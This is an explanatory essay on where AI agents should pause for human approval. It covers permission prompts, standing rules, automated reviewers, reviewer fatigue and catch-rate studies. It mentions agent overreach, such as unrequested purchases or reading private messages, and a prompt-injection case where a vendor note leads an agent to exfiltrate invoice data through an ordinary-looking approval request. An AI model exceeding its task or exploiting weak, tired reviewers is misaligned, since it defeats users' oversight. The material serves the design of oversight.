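# User characteristics and the placement of human approval checkpoints in AI agents

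## Approval checkpoints and the user traits that might move them

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine language models with ordinary software, so that the model can operate external tools such as a mail account, a browser or a command line. Because an agent can delete a file or spend money, many products make it stop at certain points, called approval checkpoints, and wait for a person to decide. Designers have to choose where to put these checkpoints, and they often choose once for all users.

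Michael and Roesner give an example of why one choice for everybody might be wrong. Suppose an agent's maker allows it to send passport details to recognised airlines and to no other website. That rule fails a user who books through a specialist travel service and wants the service to have her passport number, as well as a user who wants nobody to have theirs. The example concerns what people want, but people also differ in what they can judge, so someone might ask for a checkpoint and be very bad at using it.

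### One task, four places to stop

Suppose a user tells an agent to clear her inbox and then book a trip to Lisbon for a conference in March. The agent can read, archive, delete and send mail, and it can use a browser and her saved card.

One option is plan approval, in which the agent looks through the user's mail, writes out what it intends to do (archive the newsletters, delete old promotions, answer six short messages, find a direct flight on the 9th, book a hotel near the venue) and waits for her approval before acting. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that shows its plan in an editor, so that the user can change a step before accepting. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes something similar in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In plan mode, the agent reads and researches but normally edits no source files until the user approves. One decision covers dozens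 of actions, and the user can easily correct a misunderstanding at this stage, for example if she meant the 8th. But a plan leaves out whatever the agent hasn't run into yet. She can't tell from "delete old promotions" that last year's airline voucher is among them.

The agent could instead stop before each action and show a permission prompt, asking for example whether it may delete 212 messages, send a reply or pay £418. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) catalogue the variants of these prompts in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Some products ask about a single command, while others bundle related actions into one decision or show a before-and-after comparison of a file. Some accept only yes or no, while others let the user edit the action first or attach a comment. The information on screen ranges from a bare "Allow this action?" to the raw text of the command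 to an explanation of why the action is risky. A user who sees the £418 and the refund terms faces a different test from one who sees only a button.

A midway check can come at a natural break, such as between the inbox and the trip, or when something unexpected turns up, such as a sold-out direct flight or two emails that give different conference dates. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates two reasons for stopping at this stage: the next action may have serious consequences, or the agent may not know what the user wants and be about to put a lot of work into the wrong thing. It also separates checkpoints that a designer fixes in advance from reviews that the system raises during the run, for instance because costs are piling up. In the workflow that *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out, the agent looks for ambiguities in a plan it is about to carry out and asks about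 any unresolved choice that matters before starting work that depends on it. This requires the agent to notice the ambiguity, so it won't ask about the conference dates if it reads only one of the two emails.

At the end of a task, "review" can mean two different arrangements. In one, the agent prepares everything but holds back the last step, so six replies wait in the drafts folder and a flight waits in the basket. *Guarded Commits* (2026) builds on this arrangement. In its running example, a person reviews the assembled evidence before an agent can merge code into a protected branch, the official copy of a project. In the other arrangement, the agent finishes everything and the user looks over the results. Claude Code offers this for file edits, which a developer can let through and inspect afterwards. By the definition above, only the first arrangement includes an approval checkpoint,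 because nothing waits on the user in the second. Looking afterwards works well for archived newsletters, but it is less useful for sent mail, which the user can't take back.

### Ways of not asking each time

With a standing rule, someone decides in advance whether an agent may always take a class of actions, must ask first or may never take them. Our traveller might always allow archiving, never allow permanent deletion and require the agent to ask before any payment. Rules can conflict, so their order matters. Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and a broad ban overrides a narrow exception. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a simpler version in which the system blocks what the rules forbid, runs what they allow and refers everything else to a person.

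Many standing rules start as answers to a prompt. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the user can approve and choose not to be asked about that family of commands again. That choice saves a rule that normally applies to future sessions in the same project. Wang and colleagues object that each such approval expands what the agent may do, and nothing later reduces it. Whether to allow a request and whether to be asked again next time are separate decisions. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a questionnaire on agent permissions that separates them by offering four answers: yes and always, yes but ask again, no but ask again, and never.

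A rule also differs from an instruction typed to the agent. Claude Code's automated reviewer respects an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload the changes), but it rereads the conversation each time to find it. If the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message, the instruction no longer applies. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

In automated review, a second model decides whether to approve an agent's action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI staff, explains how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. When an action would exceed those limits, a separate agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, then approves or denies the request.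 It gives a reason for each denial so that the main agent can look for a safer approach, and repeated denials stop the run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, some requests still go to the user, such as permission to operate a desktop application.

Claude Code has a similar reviewer, which is now the default for most interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change those thresholds, which are the same for a novice and for someone who has run production systems for twenty years.

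Auto-approve goes further and lets the agent act without asking the user first. It can be used inside a sandbox or with almost no protection.

With interruption, the user watches a running agent and stops or redirects it without waiting for a question. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) gives the usual terms for the contrast: a human "in the loop" takes part in the decision, while a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in when needed. Our traveller might see the agent open a car-hire site. She never asked for a car, so she presses stop. This is overreach, an action beyond what the user requested. Interruption doesn't delay the agent while things go well, but the traveller has to be watching, recognise the problem and stop the agent before it acts, and a payment takes only about a second.

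### The candidate traits

Several user traits might affect where approval checkpoints should go. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the agent is working on, such as databases, radiology or, for the Lisbon trip, airline fare rules. System familiarity is how much the person has used this particular agent. Technical background is a general ability to read code, commands and file paths, regardless of the task. A radiologist can know scans thoroughly and have no idea what a shell command does. This matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, many prompts show the raw command, which technical users can judge but other people typically can't.

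Privacy concern is how much someone minds others seeing their data. Attitude to risk is how readily they accept a chance of loss in exchange for speed or convenience. These are separate traits, since a person who guards their passport number closely can still let an agent risk money on a non-refundable fare. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) includes privacy consciousness among the variables in its user study, along with demographics and the context of use, because earlier research had linked them to permission decisions on other computing platforms.

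Thinking style, the tendency to work through a decision step by step or to go with a first impression, is probably the most speculative candidate trait. A deliberate thinker might read the fortieth approval prompt as closely as the first, or might get bored as other users do.

A person's formal role or authority determines what she is entitled to decide, which may have nothing to do with how well she would decide it. A junior accountant may spot a wrong payment before the finance director does and still lack the authority to release the correct one. Products already separate authority from skill. In Claude Code, an administrator can turn off automated review for a whole organisation, and a developer can't override that setting, however good she is.

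### Two people who both look experienced

Domain expertise and system familiarity are the pair that people most easily confuse, since "experienced user" can mean either.

A user can be an excellent judge of an agent's actions and still misunderstand how the tool works. For example, a database engineer on her first day with a coding agent might get a prompt to approve a command that sets the status of orders to "shipped". She sees at once that the command lacks the clause specifying which orders, so it would mark every order in the company's history as shipped, and she refuses. Ten minutes later, she picks "don't ask again" on a different prompt, believing that it covers the next few minutes, and creates a rule that will still be there next month.

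A product manager might have used the same agent every working day for a year. He knows how to phrase a request, which jobs the agent tends to bungle and how to stop it quickly, but he can't read the commands it runs. When the prompt about the orders appears, it looks like the two hundred before it, and he approves it. He may be better than the engineer at sensing when the agent is behaving oddly, but that doesn't help him judge this command.

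How useful a checkpoint is therefore depends on the user. A prompt on each database command gives the engineer a real chance to prevent damage but is nearly useless to the manager. A plan in plain language, or a warning that 80,000 orders are about to change, might help him more. He might also be good at interrupting the agent, because he knows what a normal run looks like.

A company can easily count a user's sessions, but knowledge of databases is hard to observe from inside the product. If its software loosened checkpoints for users with many sessions, it would loosen them for the manager and keep asking the engineer for approval. Researchers can also mistake experience with AI tools for domain expertise. The questionnaire that *PrivacySIM* describes records familiarity with AI tools and frequency of use as separate ratings, and neither measures domain expertise. Many heavy users of coding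 agents are presumably programmers too, so heavy use and domain expertise will tend to be correlated in ordinary usage data.

Trębacz and colleagues similarly attribute people's approval of commands they don't fully understand to lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both. More prompts won't teach the manager to read database commands, and they may well tire the engineer.

### Stakes belong to the decision

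Stakes are how much is lost, and by whom, if a wrong action goes through. They can vary widely in an afternoon even though the user's knowledge and temperament stay the same, as when the agent archives a newsletter for the traveller and then pays for a flight.

Huang and Zhou sort actions by impact and reversibility, which is how fully and easily someone can undo an action. An archived message can be restored with a click, while a deleted one may sit in a bin for a month before it disappears. Refunding a ticket takes some time on the phone, and a sent email can't be taken back. Reversibility depends as much on the circumstances as on the type of action, so deleting a database table is a nuisance if last night's backup works but a disaster if nobody made one. Someone also has to notice the mistake in time, since a thirty-day bin doesn't help a person who looks for her deleted voucher on day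 forty.

Ownership also matters. By default, the reviewer in Claude Code lets the agent delete jobs it created earlier in the session but blocks it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began. The operations may be much the same, but the second puts somebody else's work at risk.

A user's own traits should also count for less when someone else would bear the loss. If the traveller likes to take chances with her own £418, that is a decent reason to ask her less often. But her appetite for risk is little reason to drop the checkpoint if her employer is paying, or if the agent is about to forward a colleague's home address to a hotel without the colleague's agreement.

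### Where users want it, where it works, where it pays

People who argue about where an agent should stop for approval are often answering different questions: where users want the agent to ask, where their review catches errors, or where a check is worth the time and attention it takes. The second question concerns the catch rate, which is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses.

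The answers can conflict for the same person. The product manager may want a prompt on every command because it makes him feel in charge, yet miss every error, while the engineer who finds the prompts maddening may catch the one bad command that matters. Even a perfect reviewer shouldn't have to approve the archiving of each newsletter, because a mistake there does less harm than the interruption. A survey can establish what people want, but not whether they would spot a bad command. An experiment with planted errors can measure the catch rate, but a designer would still need to know how common such errors are and how much harm they do.

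Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve nearly all permission prompts in Claude Code. A rate that high could come from careless reviewers, or from careful reviewers of an agent that rarely does anything wrong. Telling the two apart requires knowing which of the approved actions were bad.

Two failures of attention, habituation and automation bias, can lower the catch rate. Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt after seeing it often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes much the same thing as "approval fatigue". After forty requests to archive something, the traveller may press yes on the forty-first without noticing that it says "delete". Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, and it needs no repetition. If the first prompt wrongly describes a fare as refundable, she may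 believe it just because the agent wrote it.

Asking for approval less often might reduce habituation, but it would not help the user judge the fare. For that, she needs either the airline's own terms on the screen or enough knowledge of fare rules to doubt what she is reading.

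## Calculating when a check is worth the user's time

Designers of office software already faced a version of the checkpoint problem in the 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that added a scheduling assistant to Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want a meeting arranged. It could then draft the appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

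Horvitz chooses between these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If g is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then drafting one without asking is worth

g × (value of a wanted draft) + (1 − g) × (value of an unwanted draft)

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft is worth 1 if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, a question is worth 0.85 or 0.6, and silence is worth 0.25 or 0.8. LookOut should then stay silent when g is below 25%, ask when it lies between 25% and 80%, and go ahead above 80%. Asking is never the best outcome for a user whose wishes are known, but it is a decent compromise when they aren't.

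These thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so LookOut should be surer before it opens one. A user in a hurry loses more if the help never comes, which lowers the threshold for acting. The 1999 system had default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds by hand. It could also learn how long each user liked to read a message before being offered help.

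LookOut's uncertainty, though, was about what the user wanted, and she could resolve it by answering. A novice knows whether she wants a meeting as well as anyone does. When an agent asks to run a command, the database engineer and the product manager have to judge whether the command is wrong, which is harder. Any calculation for that case must include how often the user judges correctly.

### A rule for a single checkpoint

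The rule below is an illustration and leaves a lot out. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the user's catch rate, and c the cost of the review, mostly her time. Without a checkpoint, the expected loss is p × L. With one, she refuses a share d of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, and she pays c whether or not anything was wrong. The check therefore pays when

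p × d × L > c

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, a wrong action loses $500, and a review costs $2. An expert who catches 60% of wrong actions prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $500 = $6 of expected loss, for a net gain of $4. A novice who catches 10% prevents $1, for a net loss of $1. Both catch rates are made up. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 20%.

The rule ignores wrongful refusals, when a user blocks an action that was fine. If she refuses a share f of the correct actions and each refusal costs F in delay and rework, the condition becomes

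p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × F > c

With f at 5% and F at $20, wrongful refusals cost about 98 cents per check, and the expert's net gain drops from $4 to roughly $3. This cost matters more for nervous users. Someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate and prevents the full $10 of expected loss, so the short rule would rank her as the best reviewer in the company, but she also causes $19.60 of needless delay.

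The novice's review isn't worth her time because she misses most errors. But the errors are still there when nobody asks her, so her result doesn't show that the agent should just run the action. The table compares some alternatives, using invented figures for the automated reviewer and for the delay in reaching a colleague.

| What happens to the action | Cost of review | Expected loss remaining | Total |
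|---|---|---|---|
| It runs unchecked | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| The novice reviews it | $2 | $9 | $11 |
| The expert reviews it | $2 | $4 | $6 |
| An automated reviewer with a 50% catch rate reviews it | $0.10 | $5 | $5.10 |
| The novice's agent sends it to an expert colleague, with $3 of delay | $5 | $4 | $9 |
| A standing rule blocks it | $0 | $0 | whatever the action was worth |

Letting the action run is $1 better than asking the novice, but worse than sending the action to a competent reviewer, human or automated. Blocking the action is better than letting it run unchecked whenever the action is worth less than $10 to the user. A plainer prompt, such as one that shows how many orders will change, would only need to raise the novice's catch rate above 20% to make the check worthwhile.

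The rule also suggests when expertise should matter. With the same p and c, the expert's check is worth making once the possible loss exceeds about $167, and the novice's once it exceeds $1,000. Expertise therefore affects who should see a prompt only between those two figures, since neither user should see one below that range and both should above it. At a possible loss of $50,000, asking the novice prevents $100 of expected loss for $2 of her time but leaves $900 on every such action, so she should get the prompt and someone else should also review the action.

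### Which trait changes which term

Domain expertise mainly raises d. It can raise or lower c, since an expert reads faster but her time may cost more per hour. She may also write better instructions, which lowers p. If the engineer's clearer requests halve the error rate to 1%, she is still the better reviewer, but her check prevents $3 instead of $6.

Familiarity with the system probably lowers p as well, because regular users learn which tasks the agent does badly and stop assigning them. Its effect on d is uncertain, and d stays near zero when the product manager is asked to approve a database command. A technical background raises d when the prompt shows code or file paths, but has little effect on d when the prompt is about hotel dates.

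Privacy concern and attitude to risk change L. One traveller might regard a leaked passport number as a $500 loss and another as a $20 nuisance. The first should see a prompt that the second would find pointless. A risk-averse person minds a $500 loss more than five hundred times as much as a $1 loss, so her L is larger than the price of the ticket. A deliberate thinking style, if it has any effect, would presumably raise both d and c. The formula doesn't include formal authority. When an employer or a colleague would bear the loss, L should be their loss and not the reviewer's.

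Being able to undo an action lowers L. Suppose restoring the traveller's deleted voucher from the bin takes $5 worth of her effort, losing it for good costs her $500, and she has a 90% chance of noticing the deletion within thirty days. The expected loss from a wrong deletion is then $54.50. At a 2% error rate, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $1.09 of expected loss per check, so keeping a recoverable copy removes the need for a $2 check, whoever the user is.

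### Prompts compete for the same attention

The calculation so far uses a fixed catch rate, but the rate may fall as prompts accumulate. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes this in economic terms: each false alarm or unnecessary request leaves less attention for everything else that needs it. The designer who adds a prompt doesn't bear that loss, so products tend to include too many prompts.

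Suppose the expert reviews twenty actions a day like the one above, and each review prevents $6 of expected loss. The designer then adds thirty quick prompts a day for actions that could lose only $50. Each new prompt takes 50 cents of her time and prevents 60 cents of expected loss, so it seems just worth adding. But if the extra load cuts her catch rate from 60% to 50%, the original twenty reviews prevent $5 each instead of $6, which loses $20 a day, and the new prompts only break even. The full cost of a prompt is c plus any loss it stops the other checks from preventing, which here is about 67 cents per new prompt.

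Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the same effect with 125 hand-labelled actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A guard gives each action a risk score and refers the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of prompts, called its capacity. Beyond that, its reliability falls by two percentage points per prompt, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 prompts, the best policy refers 64% of actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% if the guard refers everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy refers 72% and lets 22% through, compared with 39%.

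As Turan acknowledges, the simulation's result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it can't show that people behave this way. It does suggest that designers could easily overlook how quickly a reviewer tires. Two equally knowledgeable reviewers might need different numbers of prompts because one tires sooner.

How much this matters depends on how steeply attention falls. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation (2026)* draws on a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of true cases they caught, dropped from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous mammogram readings. In the $500 example, that drop would reduce the value of a check from $7.80 to $6.60, well above the $2 cost. For Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25, recall would fall to 20% by the 65th prompt, and the check would only break even. Reading mammograms is different from answering permission prompts, so experiments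 on agents' actions are needed to show which decline is closer to that of users approving them.

When one person runs several agents at once, their questions also form a queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that rely on the same person and lack some piece of information, such as a delivery deadline. Each agent can search old records, carry on with other parts of its task, or ask. The model assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person and to having her answer, and another to each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent that finds the answer before she gets to its question can withdraw the question, which avoids the penalty for answering.

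They prove that no policy that scores each task separately is optimal, because a question's cost depends on which other questions are waiting. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits for the user's reply. In 864 synthetic cases, their coordinated policy cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model concerns clarifying questions and assumes that every answer is correct, which means that d, as used above, is 1 for every user. It can therefore help when many questions are waiting, but not when the user can't judge them.

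### Placing checks in a long task

A mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it, which the single-checkpoint rule doesn't account for. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) built a model for this case, starting with a study of how people look for an agent's errors.

Eight participants each supervised agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. They checked every step of the first task and checked the other four only at the end. Seven of the eight disliked checking at the end. Six said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control of a running agent.

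Participants mostly followed a pattern that Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction, redo. A participant compared the final screen with what she expected. If it looked wrong, she went through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to correction.

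The exceptions are more relevant to who should see a checkpoint. In five trials, participants failed to identify an existing error. Two were hotel bookings where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. In the other three, which used Overcooked, participants saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find where it started. Two people who knew the game very well skipped the step-by-step search and went straight to the key moments. The model leaves out this variation by assuming a clear line between right and wrong results, and a user who isn't deeply familiar with the task and so has to review it from the start.

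The model has one parameter for the agent's accuracy, the probability that each step is correct, and four for time: how long the user takes to confirm a result, to inspect one step during diagnosis, and to explain a correction, and how long the agent takes to redo a step. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j all correct) × R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + R(m − 1)]

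The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j where the first error might be, and R(k) is the shortest expected time from verified step k to the end. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If every step up to j is correct, she continues from j. Otherwise she also spends time on the search, the correction and the repeated work, and goes back to the last correct step. An algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the schedule with the lowest total expected time.

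In the paper's example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has verified the first step, the best schedule checks after the second and third steps, then at the end. From the third step, the formula gives an expected time of 2.4 units for a single final check and about 3 units for stopping after the fourth step. The extra stop isn't worth the time because the last two steps are reliable enough and quick enough to repeat.

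The best schedule has fewer checks when confirming a step takes longer, or when diagnosing errors or redoing steps is faster. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the calculated schedule has a check after almost every step when the agent's accuracy is 70% or lower, and only at the end when it is 99%. The time-saving case for midway checks therefore weakens as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues cite benchmarks of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which newer ones have long overtaken.

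### What the 48-person experiment tested

Zhou and colleagues then asked 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's midway checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place. A seventh trial contained no error, so people wouldn't expect one every time.

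Midway checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The saving was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. It also depended heavily on where the error was. Midway checks saved about 29% of the time for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but added 4.5% for late ones. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred midway checks, seven preferred checking at the end and two had no preference.

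This is good evidence that people prefer some midway checks to none, and that such checks save time when an agent goes wrong early. It is weaker evidence for the formula. No group got evenly spaced checks or checks chosen by common sense, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the exact placement helped. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues' schedule was slightly faster than the best schedule with randomly placed checks. This small gap suggests that most of the benefit comes from having about the right number of checks.

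The time saving may also be overstated. All six paired trials contained an error, but at the accuracy rates assumed in the model, about a third of runs would contain none, and a midway check would only add time to those runs.

Zhou and colleagues estimated confirmation and diagnosis times from ten people in a pilot, used the averages for everyone, and updated them after every five to ten participants. They fixed accuracy and redo time for each kind of task. They didn't fit any parameter to individual users, so the seven participants who had never used an AI agent got schedules built in the same way as the 13 who called themselves advanced users. The researchers say that confirmation and diagnosis times could be personalised, but leave this to future work because stable estimates would need much longer use.

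Personal timings would capture only part of how users differ. The model doesn't include how often users catch errors and assumes that anyone who looks at a wrong result recognises it as wrong, but people missed errors in five of the 40 early trials. A slow, careful expert would get fewer checks than a novice who clicks through in two seconds, because her confirmations take longer. Missed errors would also do extra damage, since the model treats every step before an approved one as correct. If the novice approves a bad step halfway through, any later search for the error begins after that step.

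Participants' preferences don't settle how often an agent should stop for a check. One participant wanted frequent checks for trip planning but only a final check for groceries, because they considered the cart trivial. The agents often failed at the shopping task, so the model's schedule had more frequent checks there than people expected.

### When the agent can't redo the step

Minimising time makes sense for a shopping cart, because the agent can remove a wrong item and try again. It is a bad criterion for a payment to a stranger, because the model would include the time needed to find the mistake and send the payment correctly, but not the money lost in the first payment. If that step were 99% reliable and quick to repeat, it would look like a poor place for a check.

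More frequent checks wouldn't solve this either, because in the model the user confirms a step after the agent has carried it out. A check at that point catches the wrong hotel dates before they affect the restaurant bookings, but for a permanent deletion or a sent email the user needs a permission prompt before the action. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out financial costs, social harm and irreversible loss. They suggest including these in future, along with mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

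A designer could now use the two calculations together, applying the time model to place reviews among steps the agent can repeat, and the p × d × L rule to decide which irreversible steps need a prompt in advance and whether this user is suited to answer it.

### Using experts before deployment

An organisation with a few experts and many novices might not want to rely on the judgment of whoever is using the agent. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows how experts' judgments collected before deployment can reduce the review needed afterwards.

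In one approach, a model answers a question and a second model scores the answer. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to a maximum number of rounds. Before deployment, experts mark a sample of the passing answers as right or wrong. The organisation then uses a statistical test to find combinations of passing score and round limit whose error rate is below a chosen tolerance. It adopts the approved combination that releases the most answers, and sends all other answers to a person. If the evidence isn't strong enough to approve any combination, people review every answer.

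Cho and Sun tried this on questions about company financial reports, with a 5% error tolerance and a 10% limit on the chance of choosing a rule that exceeds it. With 1,000 evaluations, the system released an average of only 2.50% of answers without review, because nothing passed the test in 27 of 30 repetitions. With 5,000 evaluations, it released 24.17%. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. Releasing answers after several high scores in a row, without any expert evaluations, either exceeded the 5% tolerance or automated at most 1.30% of tasks.

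The case study took its labels from a benchmark's answer key, with a revised automatic grader and further checks against the financial reports. No panel of working accountants marked 5,000 answers, so the study doesn't measure how much expert time the method would take or how often the experts would be wrong. If an evaluation takes as long as an ordinary review, and 5,000 evaluations remove 24% of later reviews, the time saved equals the time spent after about 20,700 tasks. A bank might handle that many tasks in a few weeks, but a small firm might never reach that number.

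The number of evaluations needed also depends on how close the system's error rate is to the limit. In one synthetic test, reaching a target level of automation took 600 evaluations when the error rate was five percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. On a harder set of financial questions, only 1.48% of the answers released under the strictest passing score had errors, yet 800 evaluations weren't enough to approve that score under the 5% limit.

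If the evaluations are sound, a novice can benefit from an expert's judgment without an expert present, which is one way to deal with a low d. But Cho and Sun's method controls which answers are released, and they leave the approval of actions to future work. The method also counts every error equally. An error rate of 1.2% might be fine for looking up last year's sales but intolerable for wire transfers, so an agent that does both would need separate limits.

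## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Whether a check is worth a user's time depends on how many bad actions she would refuse. The largest experiment on that question, which Anthropic published in August 2026, found that testers refused few. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, not on the testers' own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

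The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed about the same.

The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. Testers refused 5% of the commands the reviewer missed and 15% of those it blocked. There is therefore no sign here that humans notice different things, which is sometimes the argument for putting a human check behind an automated one, although six cases is very few.

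The action in the $500 example has a 2% chance of being wrong, and reviewing it costs $2. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the review prevents $1.36 of expected loss, so it isn't worth making. For the review to be worth making, the possible loss would have to exceed about $735 with an average tester, and $2,000 with one who has already answered 50 prompts.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, a relative drop of about 70%. The relative drop for the radiologists reading mammograms was about 15%, so the decline here looks more like the steep one Turan assumed. But Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, and these testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even when fresh. If they had all stayed at 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Showing fewer prompts would therefore have prevented only a few dozen of the 910 misses,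 unless the testers had already formed a habit of clicking yes elsewhere.

Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the command appeared late mainly for people who went through their prompts quickly, some of the decline reflects differences between people rather than fatigue.

### Is 13.6% a fair figure?

The testers risked only a folder that belonged to the study, and they might reasonably have guessed that nothing in a test environment matters. People may be much more careful when approving a command that could wipe their own project.

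In this setting, participants also lacked knowledge that a developer would normally have. At work, the database engineer knows which tables hold live orders and whether last night's backup succeeded. In a stranger's test project, she would have only her general knowledge of commands. So the experiment may have lowered the average and also narrowed the gap between experts and novices.

Other features of the study probably raised the catch rate. People often pay more attention when they know someone is evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. A command whose only flaw was a missing condition would be harder to catch.

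Anthropic does not break down its results by experience, so the average could conceal large differences between testers. If one tester in ten caught 80% of dangerous commands and the rest caught 6%, the overall rate would still be about 13%. In that case, approval prompts would be worth keeping for the few good reviewers but close to useless for most other people.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since an agent that can run for hours without stopping is presumably easier to sell. It published the result in its announcement that automated review would become the default for most subscribers. The company doesn't list the commands it used, and they may have favored the automated reviewer, which it built to block destructive and irreversible actions. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer refused during the experiment.

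These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they do mean that the catch rate for a developer working on her own project could differ from 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### What the prompt shows

People clicked through warnings long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the earlier research. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles ones they already know. Felt and colleagues (2012) reported that few users notice or understand the list of permissions shown when they install an app. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of a security warning depends strongly on its design.

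If design matters that much, a low catch rate may be partly due to the approval prompt. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that reconciles a company's supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request can't tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

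Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They worked in four groups of 20, each with a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
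| The same facts, reorganised around a statement of the overall consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the consequence statement over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30 bad requests in those cases. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis, so they present the results as exploratory.

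If each wrongful refusal costs $20 and the other figures match the $500 example, moving from the short description to the fullest prompt prevents another $3.08 of expected loss per request and adds $1.14 of needless delay. For a single request, the net saving is easily worth 17 more seconds. It might not be for the fiftieth request of the day, since people who have to read twice as much may tire sooner. This study didn't test that, because each participant saw only 12 requests.

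The experiment didn't compare types of user, but it suggests that a user may be unable to judge an action because they lack information, even if they understand the task. A reviewer who approves the invoice file may know what "summary totals only" means but have no way to see where the file came from.

### Approving everything, automated review and standing rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting the inbox and finishing the plans for a trip. The day's goals required 11 of these actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each action had the same plain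 description whichever design the participant used.

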